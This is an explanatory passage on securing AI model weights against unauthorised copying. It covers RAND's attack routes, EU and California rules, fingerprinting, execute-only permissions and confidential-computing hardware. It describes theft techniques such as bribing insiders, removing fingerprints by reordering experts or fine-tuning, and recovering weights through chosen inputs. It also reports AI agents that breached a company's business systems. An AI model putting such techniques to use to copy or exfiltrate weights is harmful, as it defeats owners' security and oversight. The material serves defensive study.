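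A single-use token also suits conversation poorly, because a conversation takes many runs, each depending on the ones before. In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) designed a token that permits a fixed number of steps and keeps track of the program's state. The user cannot go back to an earlier point and continue from there in two directions. The token grows only slightly as the number of permitted steps increases. Liu and colleagues' motivating example is access to a powerful AI model, but their proof uses an oracle, and they leave a version without one to future work.

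The hardest part of all these token schemes is the obfuscation, which would have to hide trillions of weights while letting the program calculate with them. Gunn and Movassagh treat the obfuscator as a perfect black box in their proof, but no known obfuscator can handle a program anywhere near this size.

### The size of the gap

The tokens might need only a small quantum device. A reusable copy-protected model would need far more, because the user has to reverse the calculation after each run to restore the state, which generally means running the whole calculation on a quantum computer. The state must also survive between runs. In 2009 Aaronson wrote that qubits could be stored in the laboratory for a few seconds, or minutes at most, but a customer would presumably want a program to last for months.

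Quantum hardware has improved a great deal since then. In July, IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits, each made from several physical qubits so that the machine can detect errors. The calculation included 2,415 operations on pairs of logical qubits and took about 15 minutes. IBM called it one of the largest demonstrations of its kind. K3 does 104 billion multiplications per token. Even if each multiplication took only one such operation, a single token would need about 43 million times as many as IBM's calculation, and a real multiplication takes many more than one.

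Errors would also be a problem. In *A new record in quantum error correction*, Hughes (2026) reported in November that Quantinuum's Helios processor had reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent. Even if every operation failed only that often, the 104 billion operations for each token would produce about half a million failures.

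## Telling authorised copies from unauthorised ones

A company that serves a model has to copy the weights many times, and a stolen copy can match the company's own exactly, with the same length and checksum. Nothing in the file shows whether whoever copied it had permission.

Unauthorised duplication means copying a model's weights without the owner's permission, or outside the terms of that permission. Whether a copy is authorised therefore depends on who made it, where it is and which rules applied. Two engineers might run the same command on the same checkpoint, one to set up a new server and the other to take the model to a new employer, and end up with identical files.

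Exfiltrating weights means moving them out of their owner's control, which is different from duplicating them. An engineer who breaks the rules by copying a checkpoint into a personal folder on a company server has duplicated it, but the company still controls the copy. A burglar who steals a backup disk exfiltrates the weights without duplicating them. A copy can also lose its authorisation without being moved or changed, for example when a customer's contract ends and the customer keeps the file.

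The definition of a copy has to include altered ones, because otherwise a thief could escape it by changing a single weight. Someone who rounds off every weight, or trains the model a little further, still has most of what the owner paid for. People dispute whether a model trained on another model's answers is a copy, since it need not contain any of the original weights.

### The copies a company makes on purpose

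Even a small service needs several copies. Hyperstack's K3 server had four complete sets of weight files on disk and a fifth copy spread across the memory of its 32 chips. A hundred servers of the same design would hold 500 copies. A developer will usually also have most of the following copies:

| Copy | Usual location | Same bytes as the finished checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Training storage | No, the weights were still changing |
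| Backups | Separate storage, often in another building | Yes, unless the backup software compresses or encrypts them |
| Files on each server | The server's own disks | Yes |
| Loaded weights | Processor memory | Usually the same values, divided among chips |
| Compressed versions | Servers that need a smaller or faster model | No, each weight is rounded |
| Fine-tuned versions | Research machines and customers' services | No, further training has changed the weights |
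| Copies at cloud providers | Rented data centres | Usually |
| Copies on customers' premises | The customer's machines | Usually |

A company that used checksums to search its disks for stray copies would find only exact ones. It would miss a compressed version, which might be the most convenient to steal.

Copies on customers' premises are the hardest for the owner to watch. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this account from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified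 network earlier that year. Researchers from the other American nuclear weapons laboratories also use Venado.

The armed guards protected the weights in transit. Once the weights were on a classified network, OpenAI presumably could not check remotely how many copies existed. It had to rely on the laboratory's own security, which is probably stricter than that of most AI companies. An ordinary business that runs a model on its own machines may be much less careful.

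### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual starting point for deciding how well to guard these copies. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building.

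One of the 38 routes is to find an additional copy that the owner guards less well. Every row of the table above is therefore a possible target, and even the strongest protection on the main checkpoint does not protect a forgotten backup. In several other routes, an attacker bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets a candidate hired. To the computer, the theft then looks like any other copy made by an authorised user, because only the purpose is different.

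RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. The third class includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the fifth consists of the best-funded state operations. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each route in a single operation against an average technology company. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker. If a route scored above 1 for the third class but not for the first two, the defence against it belonged in SL3. Eight of the 38 routes were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

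The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about what states can do. RAND thought its estimates might be too low, because most state operations that its interviewees knew about had never become public. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes the systems recommended for each level as preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. An SL4 label therefore means that informed people expect a system to resist a certain kind of attacker, though nobody has proved that it will.

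RAND has since extended the framework to the methods used to build models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 attack routes and propose a separate scale of five levels. They mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. A useful method may be in source code, a document or someone's head, and an employee can pass it on in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect in this respect, because they form a single digital object and an owner can at least list the files.

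### Company promises and the law

AI companies decide which copies of their models to authorise. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing frameworks that require stronger safety and security measures for models with more dangerous capabilities. These frameworks were voluntary, and a company could change its own at any time. Laws in Europe and California now put some pressure on companies to keep such commitments.

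The European rules are more detailed. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later.

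A signatory has to state which kinds of attacker its security should stop, including insiders. An appendix then lists measures for weights the company has not released:

- Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Control access to those devices, and raise an alert when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage.
- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents.
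- Give access only to the people and software that need it, and review the list at least every six months.

A company may replace any of these with something else that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change to the EU's AI Office. It must also explain how far its security follows relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study, which the Code cites.

The register is close to a practical test of authorisation, since a copy anywhere it doesn't list should not exist. But it lists only the copies the company knows about. The alert has a similar gap, because it depends on controls on the device being copied from. If an engineer leaves an unregistered copy on an old server without those controls, a thief can take it without triggering the alert.

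California's law is less specific. The weight-security duty in SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not prescribe any particular protection, but it legally binds the company to follow the framework it publishes. The company can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also black out details that would endanger its security.

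The law defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights remain unreleased while the public can use a model only through the company's servers. If the word meant "not yet on sale", the duty would end just as the company began copying the weights to many more machines.

SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so that provision would not require a company to report a thief who copied a model and just kept it. The company would have to report later if the stolen model contributed to a catastrophe covered by another of the law's definitions, but by then the warning would be of little use.

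### Copies that nobody can recall

An owner can also authorise everyone to hold a copy. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 through its own apps and programming interface, and promised on Kimi, its product site, to release the full weights by 4 November. They became public on that date. Before then, a copy held outside the company without its agreement would have been stolen, but afterwards anyone could legitimately have the same file.

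Moonshot AI cannot take the model back. If it deleted the download page, every existing copy would still work, and people could make new copies from those without involving the company. Chip makers also help copies spread. For example, TechNode reported that Huawei announced software support for running the model on two of its systems.

Any precaution that depends on the contents of the weights therefore has to come before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, though its predecessor had scored only 33. If 81 per cent turns out to be too high, Moonshot AI can publish a weaker version, but nobody has to switch to it.

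An open release can still come with conditions. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence that Moonshot AI wrote for an earlier model, Kimi K2. A business whose products had more than 100 million monthly users, or earned more than $20 million a month, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. A company that ignored this condition would be using an authorised copy in an unauthorised way. Only a court could enforce the condition, since the file works the same whether or not the name is displayed.

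A leak has the same practical result as a release, except that the owner did not choose it. RAND counts at least one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the best in the world, citing news reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND also points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

The European Code follows the same reasoning. A company must secure a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, so one company's release can remove another's duty. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One coding score would not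 make GPT-6 Astra less capable overall, but the exemption will cover more closed models each time someone releases a better open one.

This is sensible if the only aim is to protect the public, since a criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The owner may still want to protect its investment, but the Code leaves that to the owner.

### Marking each copy

An owner who finds a stolen model on someone else's server will want to know which copy leaked. If all the copies are identical, the owner cannot tell from the weights. To prepare for this, the owner can give each copy a fingerprint, which is a mark or trait that identifies it later.

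Von Neumann's copier reproduces everything in a description, including errors, and small self-replicating models inherit neutral changes in the same way. A thief who copies a weight file without altering it also copies any identifying mark in it, even without knowing the mark is there.

The owner of a model like K3 could tell authorised copies from unauthorised ones by ordering the experts differently in each copy. Each layer has 896 experts, and the file can list them in any order. If the owner swaps two experts, along with the entries the network uses to select them, the model gives the same answers as before. The owner could secretly choose 20 separate pairs and, in each copy, swap the experts in a different selection of those pairs. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, so up to 1,048,576 copies can each have a different one.

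The same freedom lets a thief remove the mark, since putting all the experts into a random order destroys the pattern without reducing the model's quality. Plain copying preserves the mark along with everything else in the file, but a thief who edits the file needs to preserve only what the model uses. A thief who knows what kind of mark to look for can therefore easily remove one that has no effect on behaviour.

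The owner could instead mark each copy by making tiny changes to selected weights. Most of these changes would disappear if a thief compressed a 16-bit model to four bits, because rounding would leave only 16 possible codes for each weight. A thief with two differently marked copies could also compare them and find every place where they differ. The copies would need to share enough marks for some to survive such a comparison.

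Another approach is to train the model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. The owner can then test a suspicious service by sending it the prompt, without access to the weights file. Different copies can have different prompts, but each copy then needs its own training, which is laborious with hundreds of copies. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate the weights for a fingerprint from a piece of text, which might make this much easier.

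Some fingerprints need no preparation because they use traits the model already has. They can show that a suspect model descends from the owner's, but every copy has the same traits, so they can't show which copy leaked.

### Whether the marks survive

A thief may change a model to remove a fingerprint, or for ordinary reasons such as fitting it onto cheaper hardware. Researchers have mostly tested fingerprints against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), rounding the weights, and pruning (removing weights or whole parts of the network).

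Secret prompts sometimes stop working after a model is fine-tuned. *PREE* (2025) measures the share of prompts that still produce the expected reply. After fine-tuning on three public collections of instructions and conversations, that share fell almost to zero for two earlier methods. The paper's own method started above 92 per cent and stayed above 50. Half is probably more than enough to identify a copy, since an unrelated model would hardly ever give even one of the secret replies by chance.

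HashChain, one of the two methods that failed, did better in another test. *EverTracer* (2025) found it fairly robust to four kinds of pruning, though these removed only 5 or 20 per cent of the model. Surviving one kind of change is evidently weak evidence of surviving another. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that its fingerprints still worked after rounding and most of its models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations.

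Existing traits seem harder to remove. *SELF* (2025) bases its fingerprint on singular values, which measure how strongly a block of weights stretches the lists of numbers passing through it. These values stay the same when the block's rows or columns are reordered, so they survive the shuffling that defeats the expert-swapping scheme. In one test, attackers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, until its performance had deteriorated too badly for the model to be worth stealing, but its fingerprint remained close to the original's.

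*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several such methods on descendants of the same model. Two methods that compare weights showed clear drops in similarity for some fine-tuned versions. The paper's own method, which is based on the course of the model's calculations, gave a similarity close to 1 for all of them. Its results also remained stable for a model that other researchers had pruned, trained at length on new text, and then fine-tuned on conversations.

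These results are encouraging, but each comes from the paper that introduced the method. The models are also small, since Llama-2-7B has only about 1/400 as many weights as K3. Some of the fine-tuning is brief, too. One test in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses 38,400 mathematics problems in batches of 64, which is 600 updates if the model sees each problem once. A rival AI company with a stolen model could afford far more training.

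A thief can also attack the fingerprint directly. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a fine-tuning method called MEraser that aims to remove implanted prompts while keeping the model useful. It also says that merging a stolen model with similar ones can hide a fingerprint partly or completely. The marks that distinguish one copy from another are the most vulnerable to such attacks, because the model works without them. After a determined effort at removal, the owner may be able to prove that a model is stolen but not where the thief got it.

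Even a fingerprint that survives every modification only identifies a copy after the loss, and doesn't stop anyone from making or running one. It can lead the owner to the customer or data centre that the weights came from, so that the owner can fix the weakness and perhaps go to court. The customer may also be a victim, since the fingerprint identifies the copy and not the person who took it. The prospect of exposure might deter a company that plans to sell the stolen model to the public, because the owner could test it with secret prompts. It would matter much less to a government that runs the model on a closed network, where the owner can't prompt the model or inspect the file.

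## Why permission to run a model includes permission to read its weights

A company can't let its servers run a model while preventing anyone from reading its weights, because running the model involves reading them in exactly the way a copying program would. Operating systems have offered permission to run a file without reading it for ordinary programs since the 1970s, and chip designers have built versions of it into hardware. If this worked for weights, it would be better than a fingerprint, which helps an owner only after a copy has leaked, because nobody can copy a file they can't read.

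### Programs that users can run but not read

Unix, the forerunner of Linux, attaches three kinds of permission to each file. Read permission lets a program read the contents, write permission lets it change them, and execute permission lets the system run the file as a program. The file's owner sets these separately for the owner, a group of users and everyone else.

A file with execute permission but no read permission is execute-only. When a user starts it, the operating system loads the instructions into memory and the processor runs them. The user gets the program's results, but an ordinary copy command fails because it can't open the file for reading.

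A file permission that allows execution but not reading stops a casual user but not a determined one, because it protects only the file, not the running program. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, the ordinary memory permissions have no setting that allows execution but forbids reading. Any other code inside the running program, such as a library it loads, can therefore read the instructions as data. The machine's administrator can ignore the file permissions.

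Execute-only permission doesn't work for scripts. A script is a program stored as text, in a language such as Python, and the processor can't run it directly. A second program, the interpreter, has to read the script and carry out its commands. The interpreter normally has the same permissions as the user who started it, so if the user can't read the script, the interpreter can't either, and the script won't run.

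An inference engine opens and reads a file of weights, much as an interpreter reads a script. The file normally doesn't need execute permission, because nobody starts it as a program.

### Execute-only memory

In *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software*, Lie, Thekkath and colleagues (2000) tried to hide a program while it was running as well. They were concerned about software piracy, which an industry group estimated had cost $11 billion in 1998. They assumed a pirate might control the operating system and tap the connections between the processor and its memory, so they trusted only the processor.

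In this design, each processor contains a private key and has a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only that processor can decrypt. A software company encrypts its program with a session key, then encrypts the session key with the public key of the customer's processor. The processor recovers the session key and uses it to decrypt the instructions as they arrive. It also tags every value the program produces, and raises an error if a different program tries to read that value. Before tagged data leaves the chip, the processor encrypts it and adds a code that reveals tampering.

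They called this XOM, for execute-only memory. A copied program would not run on a second processor, because that processor would have a different private key. The operating system could pause and restart the program without seeing its contents. The main drawback was slower memory access. Decrypting each 128-byte block from memory in software would have taken 1,792 clock cycles, though Lie and colleagues estimated that special circuits could reduce the delay to 57 cycles, including the check for tampering.

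Lie and colleagues also described the weaknesses of their design. A bug in the trusted part of the machine could reveal everything. Someone watching the memory traffic could see roughly which addresses the program used, though not what they contained. An attacker could also record a valid encrypted value and feed it back to the processor later, and the design had no strong defence against this.

Some microcontrollers, the small chips inside household appliances and industrial equipment, have a simpler kind of execute-only memory. The processor can fetch instructions from this memory, but programs can't read it as data. The chip designer Arm presents it as a way to protect firmware, the device's built-in software. But if someone can run the instructions one at a time and inspect the processor's registers (its small working stores) after each one, they can work out what many of the instructions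 do.

This kind of memory also prevents a program from reading constants stored among its own instructions. Arm explains that compilers, which produce the instructions, therefore need a special setting. A model's weights are constants too, so they can't be stored in this memory unchanged.

A compiler can get round this by building a constant into an instruction. For example, a program can use an instruction that puts the number 7 into a register, instead of fetching 7 from memory. In principle, someone could write a whole model this way, and its weights would then be part of its instructions. But the program would be several times larger than the checkpoint, and very slow, because processors run models quickly by applying one short routine to billions of weights. Anyone who could inspect the registers would still see each weight as it was loaded.

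### One kind of read for running and copying

A processor fetches instructions and loads data in separate operations, and execute permission covers only fetching instructions. During inference, the instructions come from the engine and the weights are loaded as data, so running the model requires permission to read them. The processor loads a weight into a register, multiplies it by a number derived from the user's text and adds the result to a running total. A copying program loads the same weight and writes it somewhere else. The processor checks read permission when it loads the weight, before either program uses it, so a permission that allowed inference but blocked copying would have to depend on what the program did with the weight afterward.

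Von Neumann's constructor and copier likewise both have to read the same tape, and in Pesavento's version they share a reading head.

A chip designer might try to get round this with a new permission that lets a program multiply by a weight but never read it. This fails if the program can choose what to multiply by. Take a small block of four weights, with 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second. Given the input (1, 0), the block's output is

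(3×1 + 5×0, 2×1 + 7×0) = (3, 2),

which is the first column of weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second column. K3's layers pass along lists of 7,168 numbers, so 7,168 inputs of this kind would reveal every weight in a block that takes such a list.

The new permission would therefore work only if nobody could choose the input to a single block or see its output. A customer who sends text to a finished service can do neither, because the text passes through the whole network and only tokens come back. In that case, the program around the multiplication protects the weights.

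### How much a server reads and how little it sends

Running a model and copying it both require reading the weights, but running it outputs far less data. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, might have 100 billion weights of one byte each. To produce one token for one user, the server reads about 100 gigabytes. The token is a number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can number 65,536 entries, and a larger vocabulary needs only a few more bits. The server therefore reads about 50 billion bytes for every byte it produces. For a 500-token answer, it reads 50 terabytes and outputs about a kilobyte.

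Batching, or handling several users' requests together, reduces the amount of reading per token. With 50 users, the server still reads 100 gigabytes at each step, but it produces 50 tokens, so it reads two gigabytes per token.

A sparse model such as K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so a server handling a single user reads about 52 of the model's 1,400 gigabytes per token. Batching saves less here because different tokens need different experts. Each token uses 16 of the 896 selectable experts in a layer. If the choices were random, the chance that none of 50 tokens used a particular expert would be (1 − 16/896)⁵⁰, or about 41 per cent. The server would therefore have to read about 59 per cent of the experts, along with the weights that every token uses.

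| Model and number of users | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 1 user | 100 GB | 100 GB |
| Dense model, 50 users | 100 GB | 2 GB |
| K3, 1 user | 52 GB | 52 GB |
| K3, 50 users, experts chosen at random | about 840 GB | about 17 GB |

Even in the second row, the server reads about a billion times as much as it sends.

A thief needs to read each weight only once. For the dense model, this means reading 100 gigabytes, as much as the server reads in one ordinary step. At 20 steps a second, the server already reads the whole model about 1.7 million times a day, so nobody would notice one more reading. Sending the copy out would be far more noticeable, because it is as large as 50 billion tokens of output, so some defences limit outgoing traffic.

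An operator can monitor reads of the weight files on disk more easily than reads of the weights in memory. A server normally reads its weight files only when it starts, so if a log shows another program opening them a week later, the operator has reason to investigate. The operator could also delete the files from the server once the weights are in memory. The server would then have to download them again after a crash, and that download took Hyperstack's machines about half an hour for K3.

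### Controlling the program that reads

Since permission to read the weights allows both running and copying the model, the owner has to control which program reads them and where its output can go. Unix protects passwords in a similar way. An ordinary user can't read the system's file of scrambled passwords but can change their own, because the program for changing passwords runs with the administrator's permissions. It reads and edits the file for the user and reports only whether the change worked.

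An inference server does much the same for its customers. It has permission to read the weights, and customers may only send it requests. This fits RAND's observation that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to all its weights, so "copy-resistant interfaces" can protect the weights. A person can therefore have permission to run a model without being able to read its weights, as long as they can't change the program that does the reading.

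Such an interface should be narrow, accepting only a few kinds of request and returning only what the job needs. A customer's interface might accept text and return text. One for staff who test the model might accept a list of questions and return scores. Limiting the kinds of request the program accepts leaves fewer ways to trick it into sending out something else.

But a narrow interface can sit in front of a large and complicated program, and one serious bug could let an attacker run commands on the server with the engine's full access to the weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally may also need to examine its weights, not only its text or scores, and a company that forbade this would give up some of its safety research.

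Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program should have only the access that their work requires. Salespeople and invoicing software don't need the weights, so they shouldn't be able to read them. The principle limits the inference server's access much less, because the server needs every weight to do its work.

An owner can still divide that access between machines. Each of Hyperstack's four machines stored all of K3's files but used only a quarter of the model. If the operator had split the files beforehand, each machine could have stored just its own quarter, and a thief who broke into one machine would have had an incomplete model. But the four machines would probably run the same software and have the same administrator, so someone who could break into one could probably break into the rest.

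Companies can also require two people to approve any copy of the weights, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The second person often has little basis for judging a request to copy weights to a new server, because it looks the same whether the server is for customers or for a thief. Someone who approves such requests every day may stop checking them carefully. A large service may also start new servers automatically when demand rises, without anyone approving each copy. A thief who can add a machine to the list of approved servers would then receive the weights without a separate request.

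Storing the weights in fewer places gives the company fewer sites to guard, and deleting forgotten backups is an easy first step. Reducing the number of running servers is much harder. RAND points out that frontier models usually have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Keeping only one backup would also increase the risk of losing the model to a fire or a mistake.

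A trusted insider is a problem for all these measures, because somebody has to write the engine, manage the permissions and repair the approval system. An engineer who maintains the engine could add a few lines that send the weights elsewhere, and the permissions would not stop this, because the engine is allowed to read the weights. The company can require a second engineer to review every change, but a reviewer can miss one that is well hidden. The company can also block the server from connecting to unapproved destinations, preferably with equipment that the same engineer can't alter.

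According to a 2024 indictment described by the US Justice Department, the Google engineer Linwei Ding moved trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. The department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury indicted three other engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The announcement also accuses them of transferring confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. Both allegations are about where the data went, which a company can monitor even when the employee is allowed to read the files.

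### Two cases from October 2026

Two incidents that became public in October 2026 tested some of the security around AI companies' weights, though neither is known to have involved an attempt to copy them.

The first was at OpenAI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The room had no camera when someone installed the device, but footage from elsewhere in the offices showed one of the company's engineers near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the criminal complaint says it recorded him going in and checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. The Chinese news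 site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. That is weaker than saying he had not, particularly as the investigation was still under way. The company would have to rely on its logs, and it has not said what they cover.

An audio recorder can't copy a checkpoint. It is much better suited to collecting the research methods discussed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If the allegations are true, an employee was able to enter a room he wasn't supposed to enter and leave a device there for several days. This is little evidence of whether he could have copied the weights, because nobody has accused him of trying.

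The second incident was an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Chowdhary describes the test as part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for security flaws. But according to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules, while Cathedral says it followed the standards of security research.

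Anthropic says that the agents never reached its weights or source code, that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also claims that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into the company's own software and gave up.

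If Anthropic's account is right, the incident is modest evidence for least privilege, since access to the sales and personnel systems did not give access to the weights. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and a thief would have had no reason to stop there. A state could also keep trying for months instead of days. It might use stolen internal messages to find out who works with the weights, and stolen salary records to estimate how large a bribe to offer them.

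## Encrypted weights and protected hardware

Permissions stop helping once a thief has the file, because an ordinary checkpoint works for anyone who can load it. Encryption is meant to protect the weights in this case by turning them into ciphertext, a random-looking string of about the same length that only someone with the key can decrypt. An inference engine that loaded the ciphertext would multiply by meaningless numbers and produce gibberish.

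In von Neumann's terms, the copier can still copy encrypted weights, but the constructor cannot use them without the key. Buckley and Goucher's compressed tape also needed a particular decoder, but that decoder was not secret, so anyone could build another.

The owner can then concentrate on guarding the key. AES, a standard cipher, uses keys of at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and K3's checkpoint is about 49 billion times as long. The owner can keep a key this short in a device built to hold keys, which very few people can use. But a thief who already has the ciphertext needs only those 32 bytes, and changing the key doesn't protect ciphertext that has already leaked. So the encrypted files are still worth guarding, and encrypting each copy with a different key helps because one leaked key then opens only one copy.

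Encrypting stored files is routine. Protecting the weights is harder when a server runs the model, because an ordinary processor can't do useful arithmetic on AES ciphertext, so the weights must be decrypted first.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data secret even from the people who operate the machine. Lie and colleagues' XOM processor was an early design of this kind. On today's cloud servers, the protected area is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never receives. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protected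 area to its AI chips.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. A model's owner could use this system to run encrypted weights.

| Step | What happens | Where plain weights exist on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The server holds the encrypted checkpoint | Nowhere |
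| Start | The protected virtual machine starts, and the processor measures its software | Nowhere |
| Attestation | The processor and the AI chips sign reports, which the owner's key service checks | Nowhere |
| Key release | The key service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read | Nowhere, but the virtual machine now has the key |
| Decryption | The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint | Inside the main processor |
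| Transfer | The virtual machine encrypts the weights again and sends them to the AI chips, which decrypt them | Inside the main processor and the AI chips |
| Computation | The AI chips multiply by the weights | Inside the AI chips |

The owner's own computers also hold plain weights before any of this begins, since training produces them in that form.

The key service uses attestation to decide whether to release the decryption key. The measurement is a short number derived from the software's bytes, like a checksum. The processor signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the AI chips sign reports of their own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each NVIDIA H100 has an identity key burned into it during manufacture, which only one small processor inside the chip can use. The key service releases the decryption key if the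 signatures are valid and the measurement matches software the owner has approved.

This helps against an engineer who adds a few lines to the inference engine to send the weights elsewhere. The altered engine has a different measurement, so the key service does not release the key to it. The engineer would have to get the change through review and into the approved version.

During the transfer, the weights pass through a staging area that anyone on the machine can read. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that this is acceptable because the data there is encrypted. An attacker who copies the whole stream cannot run the model from that copy.

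Sources disagree about whether the AI chip's own memory is encrypted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately be in plain form there for the chip to process them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, likewise say that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips control access to this memory but don't encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid, however, describe the weights as encrypted in the memory of Blackwell chips too. Either way, the weights must be decrypted before the chip's circuits can multiply them. The memory is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it could easily destroy the chip. NVIDIA doesn't claim that its protection covers that kind of attack.

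The inference engine inside the protected area can still read every weight. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If an outsider uses a bug to take control of the engine, the hardware keeps protecting the compromised program. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has broken into the model server and already has the unencrypted weights, so encrypted storage can no longer protect them.

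### What the protection costs and who uses it

Protected hardware used to be noticeably slower. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that protection reduced throughput on H100 chips by 4 to 8 per cent, a loss that shrank as the server handled more text at once. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off.

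| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The large slowdowns come mostly from communication, since the arithmetic runs at full speed. The main processor sends the AI chip its instructions through an encrypted channel, and each one takes about 12 microseconds longer than it would without protection. In one test, producing a token took 181 separate instructions, and protection raised the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software sent all the instructions as a single bundle, protection raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

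Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but they describe their settings in detail and report the bad results too. They did not test whether the protection is secure. They also used a single machine with eight chips, whereas K3 needs at least 16 B200s and therefore a second machine. Jain and colleagues warn that NVIDIA's protection doesn't extend to the ordinary network between racks, and that one unprotected machine in a group breaks the chain of protection. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a whole rack as one area, with performance that NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as near-native.

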